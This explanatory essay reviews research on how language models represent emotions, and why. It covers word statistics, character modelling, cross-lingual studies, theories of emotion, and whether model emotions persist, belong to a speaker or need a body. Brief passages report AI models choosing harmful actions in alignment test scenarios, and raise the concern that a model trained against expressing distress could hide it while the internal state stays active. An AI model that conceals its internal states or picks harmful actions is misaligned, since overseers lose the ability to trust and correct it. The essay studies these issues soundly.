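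Hollowell measured the arrangement of emotion representations in Gemma 2, and Soligo and colleagues tested behaviour in Gemma 3, but neither study did both. Combining the two approaches would be a hard test of the idea that post-training changes only how a model uses this arrangement. Researchers could extract the 171 emotion vectors from Gemma 3 27B's base version, its distress-prone assistant and the calmer assistant, both from stories and during conversations. If the three arrangements matched while the readings for "desperate" and "frustrated" differed, the idea would hold even where behaviour changes dramatically. If those two emotions had acquired different neighbours, post-training would have changed part of the arrangement too.

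## Why would learning to predict human text produce this structure?

Base models represent grief as close to sorrow and far from joy, although the task of predicting the next token doesn't specify how emotions should be arranged. There are three main explanations. First, emotion words may tend to appear near similar words, so any compressed record of text would separate pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones. Second, predicting what people will say and do may require a model to track what they feel. Third, human languages may already organise emotion this way, so a model picks up the organisation when it learns a language.

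### Word statistics

"Grief" often occurs near "funeral" and "joy" near "party", and storing such patterns helps a model predict words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how patterns of this kind shape a model's vectors, though it studies months, years and places rather than emotions. How often two months occur near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper proves that word vectors learned from such counts will place the months in a circle. The circle appears both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models.

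A simplified version of their argument gives a valence axis. Suppose half of all passages are cheerful and half are gloomy. Word i is more common than usual in cheerful passages by a proportion gᵢ, and rarer than usual in gloomy ones by the same proportion. If nothing else links the words, the chance of finding words i and j in the same passage is

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × (1 + gᵢgⱼ)

Suppose each word has a pleasantness score g, which is 0.6 for "joy", 0.5 for "party", −0.5 for "funeral" and −0.6 for "grief". Suppose also that how often two words occur together departs from chance by the product of their scores, gᵢgⱼ. Then "grief" and "funeral" occur together 30% more often than chance, and "grief" and "party" 30% less often. A program that has to summarise all the pairs with one number per word will recover g, up to its scale and sign.

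The result should also be hard to disrupt. Karkada and colleagues took a table of co-occurrences for 25,000 words in Wikipedia, deleted every entry that paired one month with another, and compressed the rest. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because "December" still occurred near "ski" and other wintry words. They could recover the order from a handful of strongly seasonal words, but not from words with no season, such as "one" and "seven".

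If each of Anthropic's 171 emotions were a single word in that table, their pairings would take up 171² = 29,241 of its 625 million entries, or about 0.005%. Deleting them should make little difference to a valence axis that thousands of other words share. So if the arrangement comes from word statistics, it should survive removing every sentence that contains two emotion words.

The theory predicts that the two main axes would account for equal shares of the variance if emotion words were evenly spaced around Russell's circle and their co-occurrence depended only on how far apart they are around it. In Claude the shares are about 26% and 15%, so either pleasantness affects word use more than intensity does or the words are unevenly spaced.

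A line with two ends produces an arch instead of a circle. The first component runs from one end to the other, and the second separates the middle from both ends. Valence could therefore produce something like the V that Choi and Weber found, even if the text contained no information about arousal. This effect is unlikely to be the main source of the second axis in Gemma 2 27B, because that axis is only weakly related to how extreme an emotion's valence is.

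The static-embedding controls described earlier are direct evidence for this explanation. Hollowell found that before any layer runs, the main axis correlates with human valence ratings at 0.48 to 0.51 in all six Gemma 2 models (base and assistant versions at each size). The correlation for arousal is only 0.12 to 0.18. Simple word statistics therefore explain a moderate valence axis but not the stronger axes found deeper in the models.

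Karkada and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap. When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the representations of the months become more circular from layer to layer, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't explain.

### Character modelling

Suppose a nurse tells a man in a waiting room that the surgeon would like to speak to him in private. A reader who realises that the man is afraid, even though none of these words is especially sad, can guess that he will stand up too quickly or ask whether the patient is alive. Sofroniew and colleagues argue that tracking characters' emotions helps a language model predict text in the same way.

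An early example comes from a much simpler network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were positive. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment so well that a threshold on its value classified 92.3% of film reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.9%.

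The unit also affected what the network wrote. Fixing it at a positive value produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", and fixing it at a negative value produced complaints, although some included a positive sentence.

This shows that prediction alone can produce a representation of valence that influences output. But the network need not have modelled reviewers as people, since a method that counts words and short phrases, trained on labelled reviews, had already classified 91.9% of the same film reviews correctly. The network's advantage also shrank on text unlike its training data. For example, it did poorly at judging whether image descriptions had similar meanings. It had learned what helped it predict product reviews, and a reviewer's satisfaction is much simpler than the feelings of a character in a novel.

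Better evidence for character modelling comes from the results that averaged word vectors can't reproduce, such as how the "terrified" vector responds to a dangerous dose and how steering affects Claude's decisions.

It is less clear why machinery for modelling characters would arrange emotions as people do. The reason may be that emotions with similar consequences call for similar predictions. Afraid and scared people behave alike, so the vectors for those emotions would be close together, while anger and fear lead to different actions, so their vectors would be farther apart. But if this were the reason, arousal should be at least as prominent as valence, because elated and furious people may both shout, while contented and gloomy people may both sit quietly. In the models, valence is nearly always the stronger axis.

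Sofroniew and colleagues attribute the resemblance to training on human text that "itself encodes human emotional structure". This explanation doesn't rely on character modelling and is closer to the idea that models inherit the arrangement from language.

### Inheritance from language

The idea that a few dimensions organise the meanings of words is much older than language models. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1967; first published in 1957) presented the semantic differential, the type of questionnaire that Mehrabian and Russell later adapted for emotions. Researchers have used it for concepts as varied as rivers, the moon, education and peace.

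Osgood found three dimensions in the ratings, which EduTechWiki's *Semantic differential scale* lists as evaluation, potency and activity. Evaluation, which runs from "good" and "nice" to "bad" and "awful", corresponds closely to valence. Activity corresponds closely to arousal, and potency to dominance. The two axes in Claude's emotion vectors therefore resemble dimensions that people use to judge words in general, not just words for emotions.

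In *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019) looked for the organisation in vocabularies instead of ratings. They used colexification, where a language has one word for two related concepts, as Spanish uses *pueblo* for both a people and a village. If many languages use the same word for two emotions, their speakers probably treat those emotions as similar.

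Across 2,474 languages, every language family distinguished emotions mainly by pleasantness and bodily activation. The families differed significantly in which emotions they linked, but geographically close families tended to link them in more similar ways. A model that inherits its arrangement of emotions from language should therefore show broadly the same axes in every language, but some emotions should have different neighbours in different languages.

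#### Tests in other languages

In *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure*, Ries, Deas and McKeown (2026) tested this in Qwen3-8B, Ministral-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They took 200 common words for feelings in each of English, Spanish, French and Mandarin from personal narratives about how people feel. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over up to 20 passages, and they compared these averages by cosine similarity.

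The similarities partly followed the language families. The researchers matched the words to the 24 emotion concepts in Jackson and colleagues' networks, which group the concepts into communities. In all three models, the English, French and Spanish words fit the Indo-European communities better, relative to the Sino-Tibetan ones, than the Mandarin words did (p = 0.011 to 0.031).

"Frustration" gives a more concrete example. Earlier linguistic research found that English speakers place it closer to anger, while Spanish and French speakers place it closer to weaker, more withdrawn feelings such as sadness. These are some of the nearest neighbours in the Qwen model:

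| Word | Near neighbours | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| frustrated (English) | annoyed, irritated, angry | 0.74, 0.72, 0.63 |
| frustrado (Spanish) | desanimado (discouraged), desesperado (desperate), angustiado (distressed) | 0.64, 0.60, 0.58 |
| frustré (French) | vexé (offended), énervé (irritated), furieux (furious) | 0.54, 0.51, 0.49 |

The Spanish result matches the earlier research well. The French result is less convincing than Ries and colleagues suggest, because the five nearest neighbours in all three models include "furious" as well as gentler words such as "disappointed" or "depressed".

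Despite these differences, the languages share much of their arrangement. After the researchers removed the general similarity between words of the same language, they sorted all 800 words into communities. In the middle layers, 61 to 81% of translation pairs fell into the same community, compared with 16 to 21% expected by chance.

Ries and colleagues also measured how easily a simple program could learn human valence and arousal ratings from the activations. Valence was easier to learn than arousal in every model. For French and Spanish words, but not Mandarin ones, the valence ratings of their English translations were easier to learn than the ratings of the original words. The models may arrange words in other languages partly according to English. But the English ratings could also be more reliable, particularly since the French ratings did not come from native speakers.

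In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found valence and arousal in versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3, in both English and Chinese. But their method built in some of the resemblance to humans, because they used databases of human word associations to choose the words for each of 26 emotions and gave the emotion labels to the program that produced the final maps. Ries and colleagues provide better evidence of structure that the models learned themselves, because they compared words without using emotion labels to shape the similarities.

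### The match compares language with language

These explanations differ in how they describe the model, but in all of them the arrangement comes from human language. The human data used for comparison also come from language. Anthropic's benchmark consists of people's ratings of emotion words. Choi and Weber also used ratings of individual words, from a collection called ANEW, and Ries and colleagues used word ratings in all four languages.

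Both sides of the comparison therefore come from human language. People who learned English judged what words such as "terrified" mean, and a model that learned from English text processed stories written to illustrate those words. If the results agree, the model has learned a conceptual structure that it shares with people, but this doesn't show that it has the feelings the concepts refer to.

The same kind of match occurs for concepts that we would not expect a text model to experience. Karkada and colleagues note that language models trained only on text represent hues as a colour wheel. These models also place the months in a circle.

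We can express the point as a change in odds:

odds of feeling after the match = odds before × P(match if it feels) / P(match if it doesn't)

If learning from text is enough to produce the match, then the match is highly likely whether or not the model has feelings, and finding it hardly changes the odds in either direction. To use it as evidence of feelings, someone would have to show that text alone was unlikely to produce it. That is harder to argue because even static embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector, produce part of the match.

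Replacing the word ratings with data on people's experiences would help only partly. *A shared structure for emotion experiences from narratives, videos, and everyday life* examines how people feel in a range of situations, but relies entirely on self-report. Participants judged their own experiences, which is closer to feeling than judging a word is, but they still used verbal scales.

The match still shows that a system can learn from text much of how humans organise emotion concepts, without having a body and without anyone teaching it which emotions are similar.

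### What would tell the explanations apart?

Much of the evidence fits all three explanations. Under each, we would expect base models to represent valence, near-synonyms to have similar vectors, and models from different companies to arrange emotions in broadly similar ways. All three also fit the results of *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025), which extracted emotion directions from neutral sentences rewritten to express different emotions. The paper found that Llama 3.1 encoded emotions in similar ways across eight other datasets, which varied in language and writing style.

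Comparing models of different sizes doesn't clearly show which explanation is right. Hollowell found that the first component's share of the variance falls from 31.6% in the 2-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2 to 26.7% in the 27-billion-parameter one, while its correlation with valence hardly changes. Larger models may make finer distinctions because they predict characters better, or because they have room to store weaker word patterns. Google also trained the two smaller sizes to imitate a larger model, so size is not the only difference.

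The differences between languages are evidence against the idea that every model would learn the same arrangement regardless of its text. But they don't help decide between the inheritance and word-statistics explanations, because Spanish speakers' understanding of *frustrado* also affects which words they use around it. The two explanations are better seen as parts of one account, in which people's shared concepts shape how they write and the resulting word patterns let a model learn those concepts.

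Word statistics and character modelling are more distinct, because they imply different amounts of computation. Current evidence suggests that word associations are enough to produce a rough layout of emotions but miss details such as who is angry with whom. Tracking characters is a plausible reason for a model to learn those details. A richer record of word associations might also capture some of them, so it isn't settled how much each explanation accounts for.

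Changing the training text would test the explanations more directly. For each change below, researchers could train a model and then extract the vectors from ordinary stories:

| Change to the training text | If word statistics are enough | If character modelling is essential | If emotion vocabulary provides the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words within each passage | The main axes survive | The arrangement becomes much weaker | The main axes survive |
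| Remove all emotion words but keep the events | Most of the arrangement survives | Most of the arrangement survives | The arrangement becomes much weaker |
| Keep emotional reviews but remove stories and dialogue | Valence survives | Distinctions based on behaviour become weaker | The arrangement survives if the reviews use enough emotion words |

Existing experiments approximate parts of this table. Static embeddings ignore most word order, so their moderate valence axis suggests what a model could learn from shuffled text. They are also much simpler than a language model, so their weak arousal axis may be due to the method rather than the text. Radford and colleagues' network learned valence from reviews alone, but they tested it only for positive and negative sentiment.

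The result for months is the closest we have to a test of missing emotion words. Karkada and colleagues deleted pairs from the word counts before computing the vectors, so the vectors had to be learned without those pairs. Barenholtz removed comments containing emotion words only after the vectors had learned from text that included such words.

Anthropic's method is well suited to the missing test because its stories don't name their emotions. A model trained without any emotion words, such as "guilty" and "ashamed", could still read the stories.

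A model trained on very little human text would test the broader question of whether the arrangement needs human language at all. Text written by another language model wouldn't be suitable, since that model would pass on what it had learned from people. A better candidate would be an agent that learns to act in a simulated world without language. If it developed something like valence, the axis could come from pursuing goals as well as from text. The maze experiments discussed earlier can't show this, because their models had already learned from human writing.

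Ministral provides a weaker version of this test. Its developers emphasised European languages, and valence was harder to recover in Mandarin than in the other three languages. In Qwen, which was trained on much more Mandarin, valence was about as easy to recover in Mandarin as in French and Spanish. Ries and colleagues think the amount of Mandarin text explains the difference, but the companies haven't published the exact mix of languages in their training data.

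### Could better text produce a calmer model?

If models learn their emotional patterns from pretraining text, developers might improve those patterns by changing the text. Sofroniew and colleagues propose including more examples of healthy emotional regulation, resilience and balanced expression. They suggest that some of these examples could feature AI characters, or Claude specifically, so that they influence the Assistant more.

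Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that shaping emotional behaviour during pretraining could be more robust than correcting it later, but they did not test this. One reason they give is that a model penalised for expressing distress might learn to hide it while the internal representations remain active.

The closest evidence concerns how AI systems behave rather than their emotions. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters whose training text differed in how it portrayed AI. For two of them, the researchers added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, amounting to about 1% of the training text. They then gave each base model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the harmful one:

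| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it also helped in scenarios the researchers had written no documents about. The benefit lasted through post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the post-trained model that had seen good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

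The method was also fairly practical. Adding the documents only during the last 10% of base-model training produced most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points.

After post-training, however, the model that had seen extra examples of badly behaved AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier to correct later. If emotions work similarly, removing despair and rage from the training text could leave a model less able to handle them. Sofroniew and colleagues are similarly concerned that suppressing negative emotion representations during later training could stop a model from recognising situations that should worry it.

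Curating text would probably change which emotions the model associates with the Assistant more than how it arranges them. Thousands of words contribute to the arrangement, so a small set of documents about calm assistants is unlikely to move "calm" away from "serene". The same documents might greatly change what the model predicts an assistant will do after failing a task five times. Removing emotionally charged text would leave most of the web untouched. *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026) analyses 10 million web documents and finds that most are neutral or happy, with a long tail of more emotionally charged text.

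Later training, which can use far less data than pretraining, is another possible explanation. The later training that made Gemma 3 calmer used only 280 pairs of replies. To get calm examples, Soligo and colleagues added reassurance to their prompts, which lowered Gemma's average frustration score from 4.3 to 2. Since 10.5% of the replies were still highly frustrated, the researchers kept only conversations that scored 0 or 1 throughout, then removed the reassurance before training on them.

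A fair comparison would start with two copies of a partly trained model. Researchers could add documents about calm assistants to the last part of one copy's pretraining, and train the other on calm replies after pretraining. They could then give both copies impossible tasks and measure the "desperate" vector's activation and the written replies. If both copies wrote calmly but the activation stayed low only in the copy with the added documents, that would support Anthropic's reason for preferring to intervene in pretraining.

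## How far does the resemblance to human emotion go?

The comparisons so far have mostly used Russell's circle as the human standard, but psychologists disagree about whether emotions are arranged that way. Human emotions also last for a while, belong to someone, and involve a body. A map of concepts leaves out these features, and Claude's emotion vectors are much less human-like in these respects.

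### Four theories of emotion

Russell's theory treats emotions as points on a few continuous dimensions. The psychologist Paul Ekman instead proposed a few basic kinds of emotion, including happiness, sadness, anger and surprise. His evidence came from facial expressions. In one task, people read stories that each involved one of six emotions and picked the matching face.

In 2017, Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner argued for many more categories that shade into one another along gradients. They collected 2,185 short videos and asked people how each one made them feel. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, which reuses their data, reports that 853 people took part. Some gave yes-or-no answers for 34 emotion categories, and others rated the videos on 14 dimensions. Cowen and Keltner concluded that there were 27 distinct varieties of emotional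 experience.

Lisa Feldman Barrett argued in 2017 that the brain constructs an emotion afresh each time from bodily signals and learned categories. On this view, two episodes of fear may have little in common beyond being categorized as fear.

These theories are about people, but each suggests something about how a human-like set of emotion vectors might look:

| Theory | What we would expect in a model |
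|---|---|
| Russell | Two axes that account for most of the differences, with no gaps between emotions |
| Ekman | A few tight groups with empty space between them |
| Cowen and Keltner | Many groups, with in-between emotions linking neighbours |
| Barrett | Patterns that change with the situation and the language, with no fixed pattern for each emotion |

The evidence partly fits all four theories. Pleasantness and intensity are the largest axes in Claude's representations of emotion, but most of the variation lies along other axes. Joy, anger and fear form recognisable families, but the boundaries between families are soft, at least in Gemma 2. Some emotions also have different neighbours in different languages, as we would expect from Barrett's theory.

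#### Why the geometry doesn't decide

Principal components find axes in almost any set of vectors, and k-means finds groups in almost any set, so finding both is weak evidence for either kind of theory. For example, suppose emotions really came in four separate kinds, and all the words within a kind had exactly the same vector:

| Kind | Vector |
|---|---|
| Joy | (3, 1) |
| Contentment | (3, −1) |
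| Anger | (−3, 1) |
| Sadness | (−3, −1) |

If each kind has the same number of words, the variance is 9 along the first number and 1 along the second. The first component is therefore pleasantness, with 90% of the variance, and the second is intensity, with 10%. This looks like support for Russell even though no words lie between the four points. Conversely, k-means with k = 4 would return four families even if the words were spread evenly around a circle.

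Lin, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Structure of Emotion*, argue that dimensions and clusters are compatible descriptions of the same data. They also show how much the number of dimensions depends on the method. Two of them had earlier used the same videos as Cowen and Keltner but found three dimensions instead of 27: valence, arousal and one they called generalizability.

One reason is that the other study had people rate the videos on 28 continuous scales, while Cowen and Keltner's result came from yes-or-no categories. Cowen and Keltner also counted every statistically reliable dimension, even those that explained very little of the variation, while the other study counted only the few that explained most of it.

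The same choice would affect any count for Claude. Each emotion vector comes from 1,200 stories, so even tiny differences between emotions could be reliable. If stories about one emotion scatter along some direction with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the difference between two emotions' averages is

σ × √(2 / 1,200) ≈ 0.04σ

A difference of only 0.1σ would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero if the stories were independent. They share 100 topics, so this assumption overstates the precision. Claude's vectors could therefore have two or three dimensions by one standard and dozens by the other.

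Lin and colleagues add that the theories partly describe different things. Ekman studied signals from faces, Russell mostly studied the meanings of words, and Cowen and Keltner studied people's judgments of their own feelings. Anthropic's vectors come from stories written to illustrate emotion words, so they are closest to Russell's evidence. Their resemblance to Russell's map is weak evidence that Ekman was wrong about faces.

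#### Emotions without labels

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences found both categories and gradients in a study that did not ask models to name any emotions. They showed models three video clips at a time and asked which one differed most from the others in the feelings it evoked, according to Zhao Guangli's (2026) report in *China Science Daily*. Models that can't process video read descriptions instead. The 2,180 clips apparently came from Cowen and Keltner's collection, since the human ratings cover the same 34 categories and 14 dimensions.

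The researchers used over 12 million such choices to build a 30-dimensional map for each of the two types of model. The maps correlated with both the categories and the dimensions. Clips that evoked similar emotions were close together, but the transition from amusing clips to frightening ones was smooth.

The map from the models that watched the videos also predicted people's brain activity as they watched the same clips. In areas such as the temporoparietal junction, it did at least as well as human emotion ratings. Predicting brain activity is a harder test than matching word ratings. But these areas help people understand one another, so the match may reflect how people interpret an emotional scene rather than what they feel.

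#### Finer distinctions

A better test of Claude's vectors would use pairs of emotions that valence and arousal can't separate. *Functional Emotion Without Character*, by the psychologist Marzieh Zare, gives several. Guilt is about an act, while shame is about the self. Anger responds to a slight against oneself, and indignation to the violation of a norm. Embarrassment depends on an audience in a way that guilt doesn't.

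Claude's vectors for "guilty" and "embarrassed" belong to different families. The difference might be whether other people are present, or it might be that embarrassed characters blush and guilty ones lie awake. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations with stories in which a character makes the same mistake alone or in front of colleagues.

### Does an emotion last?

Someone who has just received terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Psychologists call this emotional inertia. *SCoPE* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions in conversations, summarises research showing that people's past emotions help predict their later ones. Emotions also fade towards a baseline, at a rate that depends on the person and the situation.

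Claude's vectors follow the text much more closely. In one transcript, a user wants to "maximize engagement" with a mobile game among young, lower-income players who spend heavily on its chance-based features. The "angry" vector is active while the Assistant reasons about the possible harms. It weakens when the Assistant refuses, and falls much further when the Assistant asks whether it can help with something else. A person who calmed down after refusing would probably take longer than a few sentences to do so.

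#### The search for a lasting state

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to find a representation of a character's emotion that stays active whatever the character is talking about. They generated dialogues with an introduction describing a character's emotional state, then varied whether the character showed it. They used the activations from that character's turns to train a logistic regression classifier, which weighs the numbers in an activation to choose among 15 emotions. These are its scores on the 10% of the data that they held back for testing:

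| What the character does | Emotion correctly identified |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |
| Guessing | 6.7% |

These scores suggest that the model tracks emotions that a character isn't showing. But the classifier failed on ordinary documents. The passages that activated it most contained little recognisable emotion, and even those activations were weak. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

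The scores give some reason to doubt that the classifier detects the speaker's own emotional state. It did better when characters discussed other people than when they openly expressed their own emotion. It also scored low on neutral topics, where a lasting mood would be most distinct from the emotion of the current words.

#### Recalling an emotion

The researchers suggest that if Claude has a lasting state, it may be nonlinear, which this kind of classifier would miss. It may instead exist only in what the model has stored about earlier tokens and can look up through attention.

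For each token, attention stores a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds content. A later token produces a query, q, and gives earlier token j the weight

wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where kⱼ is the key for token j and d is the number of entries in each key. The later token then receives the stored values in proportion to these weights.

Suppose a user mentions that their dog has died, and the model stores a value with a sadness reading of 10. While the model helps with a shopping list, it might give that value a weight of 0.01, which adds only 0.1 to the current reading. If the user then asks what to do with the dog's basket, the weight might rise to 0.4, which adds 4, so the sadness returns even though nothing kept it active in between.

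*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, argues that the conversation's emotional history shapes what the model does now, which is functionally similar to having a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues also doubt that persistence should be required, because brains need ongoing activity to maintain a state, while a language model can retrieve the relevant information when needed.

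The two mechanisms could still have different effects. A person put in a bad mood by bad news might judge a stranger's job application more harshly, even though the news has nothing to do with the applicant. A model that relies on recall would do the same only if it retrieved the bad news while processing the application. The better attention is at retrieving only relevant information, the less the model's "mood" should affect unrelated tasks.

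Zhang and Zhong (2025) provide some evidence in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* that emotional information persists. They trained classifiers on the activations of several Qwen3 and Llama models, and the classifiers could still detect the emotional tone of the user's message hundreds of tokens later, although the signal faded. The classifiers could also pick up nonlinear patterns.

But this doesn't show that the models had a lasting emotion of their own. A reply to a grieving user usually keeps discussing the loss, so the model's activations would carry information about grief anyway. A better test would change the subject completely and then check whether the earlier emotion was still detectable.

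### Whose emotion is it?

People normally experience emotions from a single point of view. I may know that you are angry, but your anger and mine play very different roles in my life. Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether Claude treats the Assistant's emotions as special in this way by generating dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant were separately assigned emotions, such as an excited human and a melancholy assistant.

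They then computed four sets of vectors, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was. The sets fell into two groups:

| | During the human's turn | During the Assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
| The Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of "present speaker" vectors were very similar to each other, and so were the two "other speaker" sets. But the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

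This lets the model represent both speakers' emotions at once. As a simplified example, suppose the present speaker's joy lies along (1, 0) and the other speaker's along (0, 1). The activation (3, −2) represents the present speaker as happy and the other as unhappy, and either value can change without affecting the other.

The vectors work like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is speaking, rather than like the names "Claude" and "Ana". When the researchers replaced the human and the Assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", they found much the same vectors. The vectors from the original stories, which often describe characters in the third person, were closer to the present-speaker vectors than to the other-speaker ones.

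The present-speaker and other-speaker vectors arrange the emotions in a similar way, so the human-like structure appears at least twice, in different directions. The other-speaker vectors also seem to contain some information about how the present speaker might react. The researchers suggest that this could help regulate the emotional course of a conversation.

Responding to an emotion without copying it is useful for an assistant, and other models do this too. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found that in 77% of examples, the user's emotion was less evident in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's response than in the user's message. The biggest drops were for "angry" and "furious".

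Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that Claude lacks a privileged point of view partly because of how it developed. Humans act as agents from birth, while a language model first learns to continue text by and about many people, and only later learns to play one particular character. They also acknowledge that they used synthetic stories and dialogues, and may have missed a representation specific to the Assistant.

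#### Pain directed at the model

Some evidence suggests that models do treat harm to themselves differently. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) computed a direction for pain in 25 models by comparing painful situations with controls such as fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They tested it on conversations in which someone harmed the model, the user was suffering, or neither happened.

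The pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to the user's suffering, while directions for fear and negative emotion did the opposite. Similarly, in one of Anthropic's transcripts, Claude's "afraid" vector became active as the Assistant considered whether a user's nonsensical message was a sign of disordered thinking. In both cases, fear seems to include concern for someone else.

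This result challenges the idea that models use the same representations for everybody's emotions, but it doesn't establish that they have a special representation for themselves. The pain direction may respond to the pain of whoever is speaking, and the model is the speaker when it replies. The direction also separates pain from the controls in base models, which have not yet learned to play an assistant. Repeating the conversations with an ordinary named character in the model's place would help show whether the direction is specific to the model or responds to whoever is speaking.

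### Emotion without a body

Fear changes a person's heart rate, hormones and facial expression, and some theories treat bodily states as the basis of emotion. Claude has no body, so its emotion vectors can't represent changes in its own heartbeat, though they can represent descriptions of people's heartbeats. Such descriptions are common in the stories used to extract the vectors.

How much this difference matters depends on the theory of emotion. If emotions are social signals from the face, a text model has none. If they are constructed from bodily sensations and learned categories, the model could have the categories without the sensations. The second view is Barrett's, and Sofroniew and colleagues note that Claude partly fits it because it learned its emotion concepts from language and culture.

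*Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that emotional character depends partly on whether a system has something at stake. Zare proposes a requirement called "regulatory embodiment", in which internal variables affect the system's ability to keep operating, and the system monitors them and changes its behaviour accordingly. A robot that must manage its battery and avoid damage could meet this requirement without anything like a human body. Zare's other two conditions for emotional character are continuity over time and an integrated model of the self. Zare does not propose regulatory embodiment as a test of consciousness.

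One objection is that a text model can also monitor its condition if someone describes it in the prompt. Zare replies that the model can ignore the description, or a later instruction can contradict it, while a flat battery stops a robot whatever anyone says. The description would count only if it constrained the model as firmly as the battery constrains the robot.

One of Anthropic's transcripts is a borderline case. During a long programming session, the Assistant notes that it has used 501,000 tokens and needs to be efficient. At that point the "desperate" vector becomes more active and the "happy" vector becomes less active. The Assistant can't continue once its token budget runs out, so its situation looks a little like that of an animal running short of energy.

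However, the vectors may be responding only to the statement about the budget. Researchers could test this by giving the model a false figure. If the "desperate" vector tracked the false figure rather than the actual budget, the state would be less like hunger, which people feel even when told they have just eaten. It could still be like fear, since false alarms also frighten people. Researchers would therefore learn about the kind of stake involved, but not whether the state counts as an emotion.

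### The case against "functional emotions"

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross challenged Anthropic's terminology in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (June 2026). *Nature Human Behaviour* later published their argument under the title *Large language models do not have emotions*.

Goldenberg and Gross would accept an emotion in a language model if it worked in a way comparable to emotion in a crowd, so their objection isn't that Claude lacks a body or conscious feelings. They point out that a crowd facing a common threat can show something like collective fear, even though no single body contains it. Its members focus on the threat, make decisions faster and keep behaving differently until the danger passes.

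Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions mainly do two things, which are to help people interpret situations and to reorganise how they think and act in response. Claude partly meets the requirement for interpretation, because its vectors respond to the meaning of a situation and not just to emotional words. But Goldenberg and Gross see problems with how uniform its representations are, and with the lack of evidence for reorganisation.

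#### Uniform vectors and variable brains

The same event can frighten one person and excite another, depending on how they appraise it. Goldenberg and Gross cite a review by Kristen Lindquist and colleagues, which combined hundreds of brain-imaging studies and found no brain regions consistently and specifically linked to individual emotions. More recent work by Ajay Satpute and colleagues suggests that the brain's representations of emotion are widely distributed and vary between people, contexts and episodes.

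Claude, by contrast, has a single vector for fear. Goldenberg and Gross think the vector looks more like the meaning of a word than like an emotion that arises anew in each situation.

This contrast is weaker than it appears, because averaging over stories hides variation within an emotion, as noted earlier. Suppose each fear story's activation combines a shared part of length 1 with a part of length 10 that is peculiar to that story and points in an unrelated direction. The cosine similarity between one story and the shared part is then only

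1 / √(1² + 10²) ≈ 0.10

Averaging over 1,200 stories shrinks the peculiar part to about 10 / √1,200 ≈ 0.29. The cosine similarity between the average and the shared part is

1 / √(1² + 0.29²) ≈ 0.96

The average of Claude's activations across stories about fear would look like a clear signature of fear even if the activations for individual stories had little in common. To compare Claude with the brain on this point, researchers would need to report how much the activations vary from story to story.

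The brain-imaging review looked for brain regions associated with particular emotions, whereas an emotion vector is a pattern spread across the model's whole residual stream. Claude doesn't have a separate region for fear either. Satpute's findings are more relevant because they concern distributed patterns, but part of the variation they describe is between individuals, and Anthropic studied only one model.

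#### Attention, speed and motivation

In the stronger part of their critique, Goldenberg and Gross find no equivalent in Claude of the changes in thought and motivation that come with human emotions. Fear makes people concentrate on a threat, decide faster and want to escape. Anger makes them more inclined to confront someone, and positive emotions broaden what they notice and think about. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of the emotion itself. Claude's vectors, they say, alter the output "in the same way that any other contextual feature influences generation".

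They argue that this follows partly from the model's design, because it performs the same sequence of calculations for every token. But the attention weights in the formula above can still vary, because they depend on queries and keys, which the model computes from its current activations. Adding an "afraid" vector can therefore change which earlier tokens the model draws on. Experiments would be needed to show whether it narrows attention, as fear does in people.

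*From Encoding to Generation* reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while writing its replies, gave emotion-related words in the user's message 1.89 times as much attention per token as other words. So emotional content attracts attention, but this doesn't show that an emotional state changes what else the model attends to. To test that, researchers would need to strengthen the model's representation of "afraid" and check whether attention shifted towards threats and away from everything else. Attention in a language model is also a way of combining information, and it may not play the same role as human attention.

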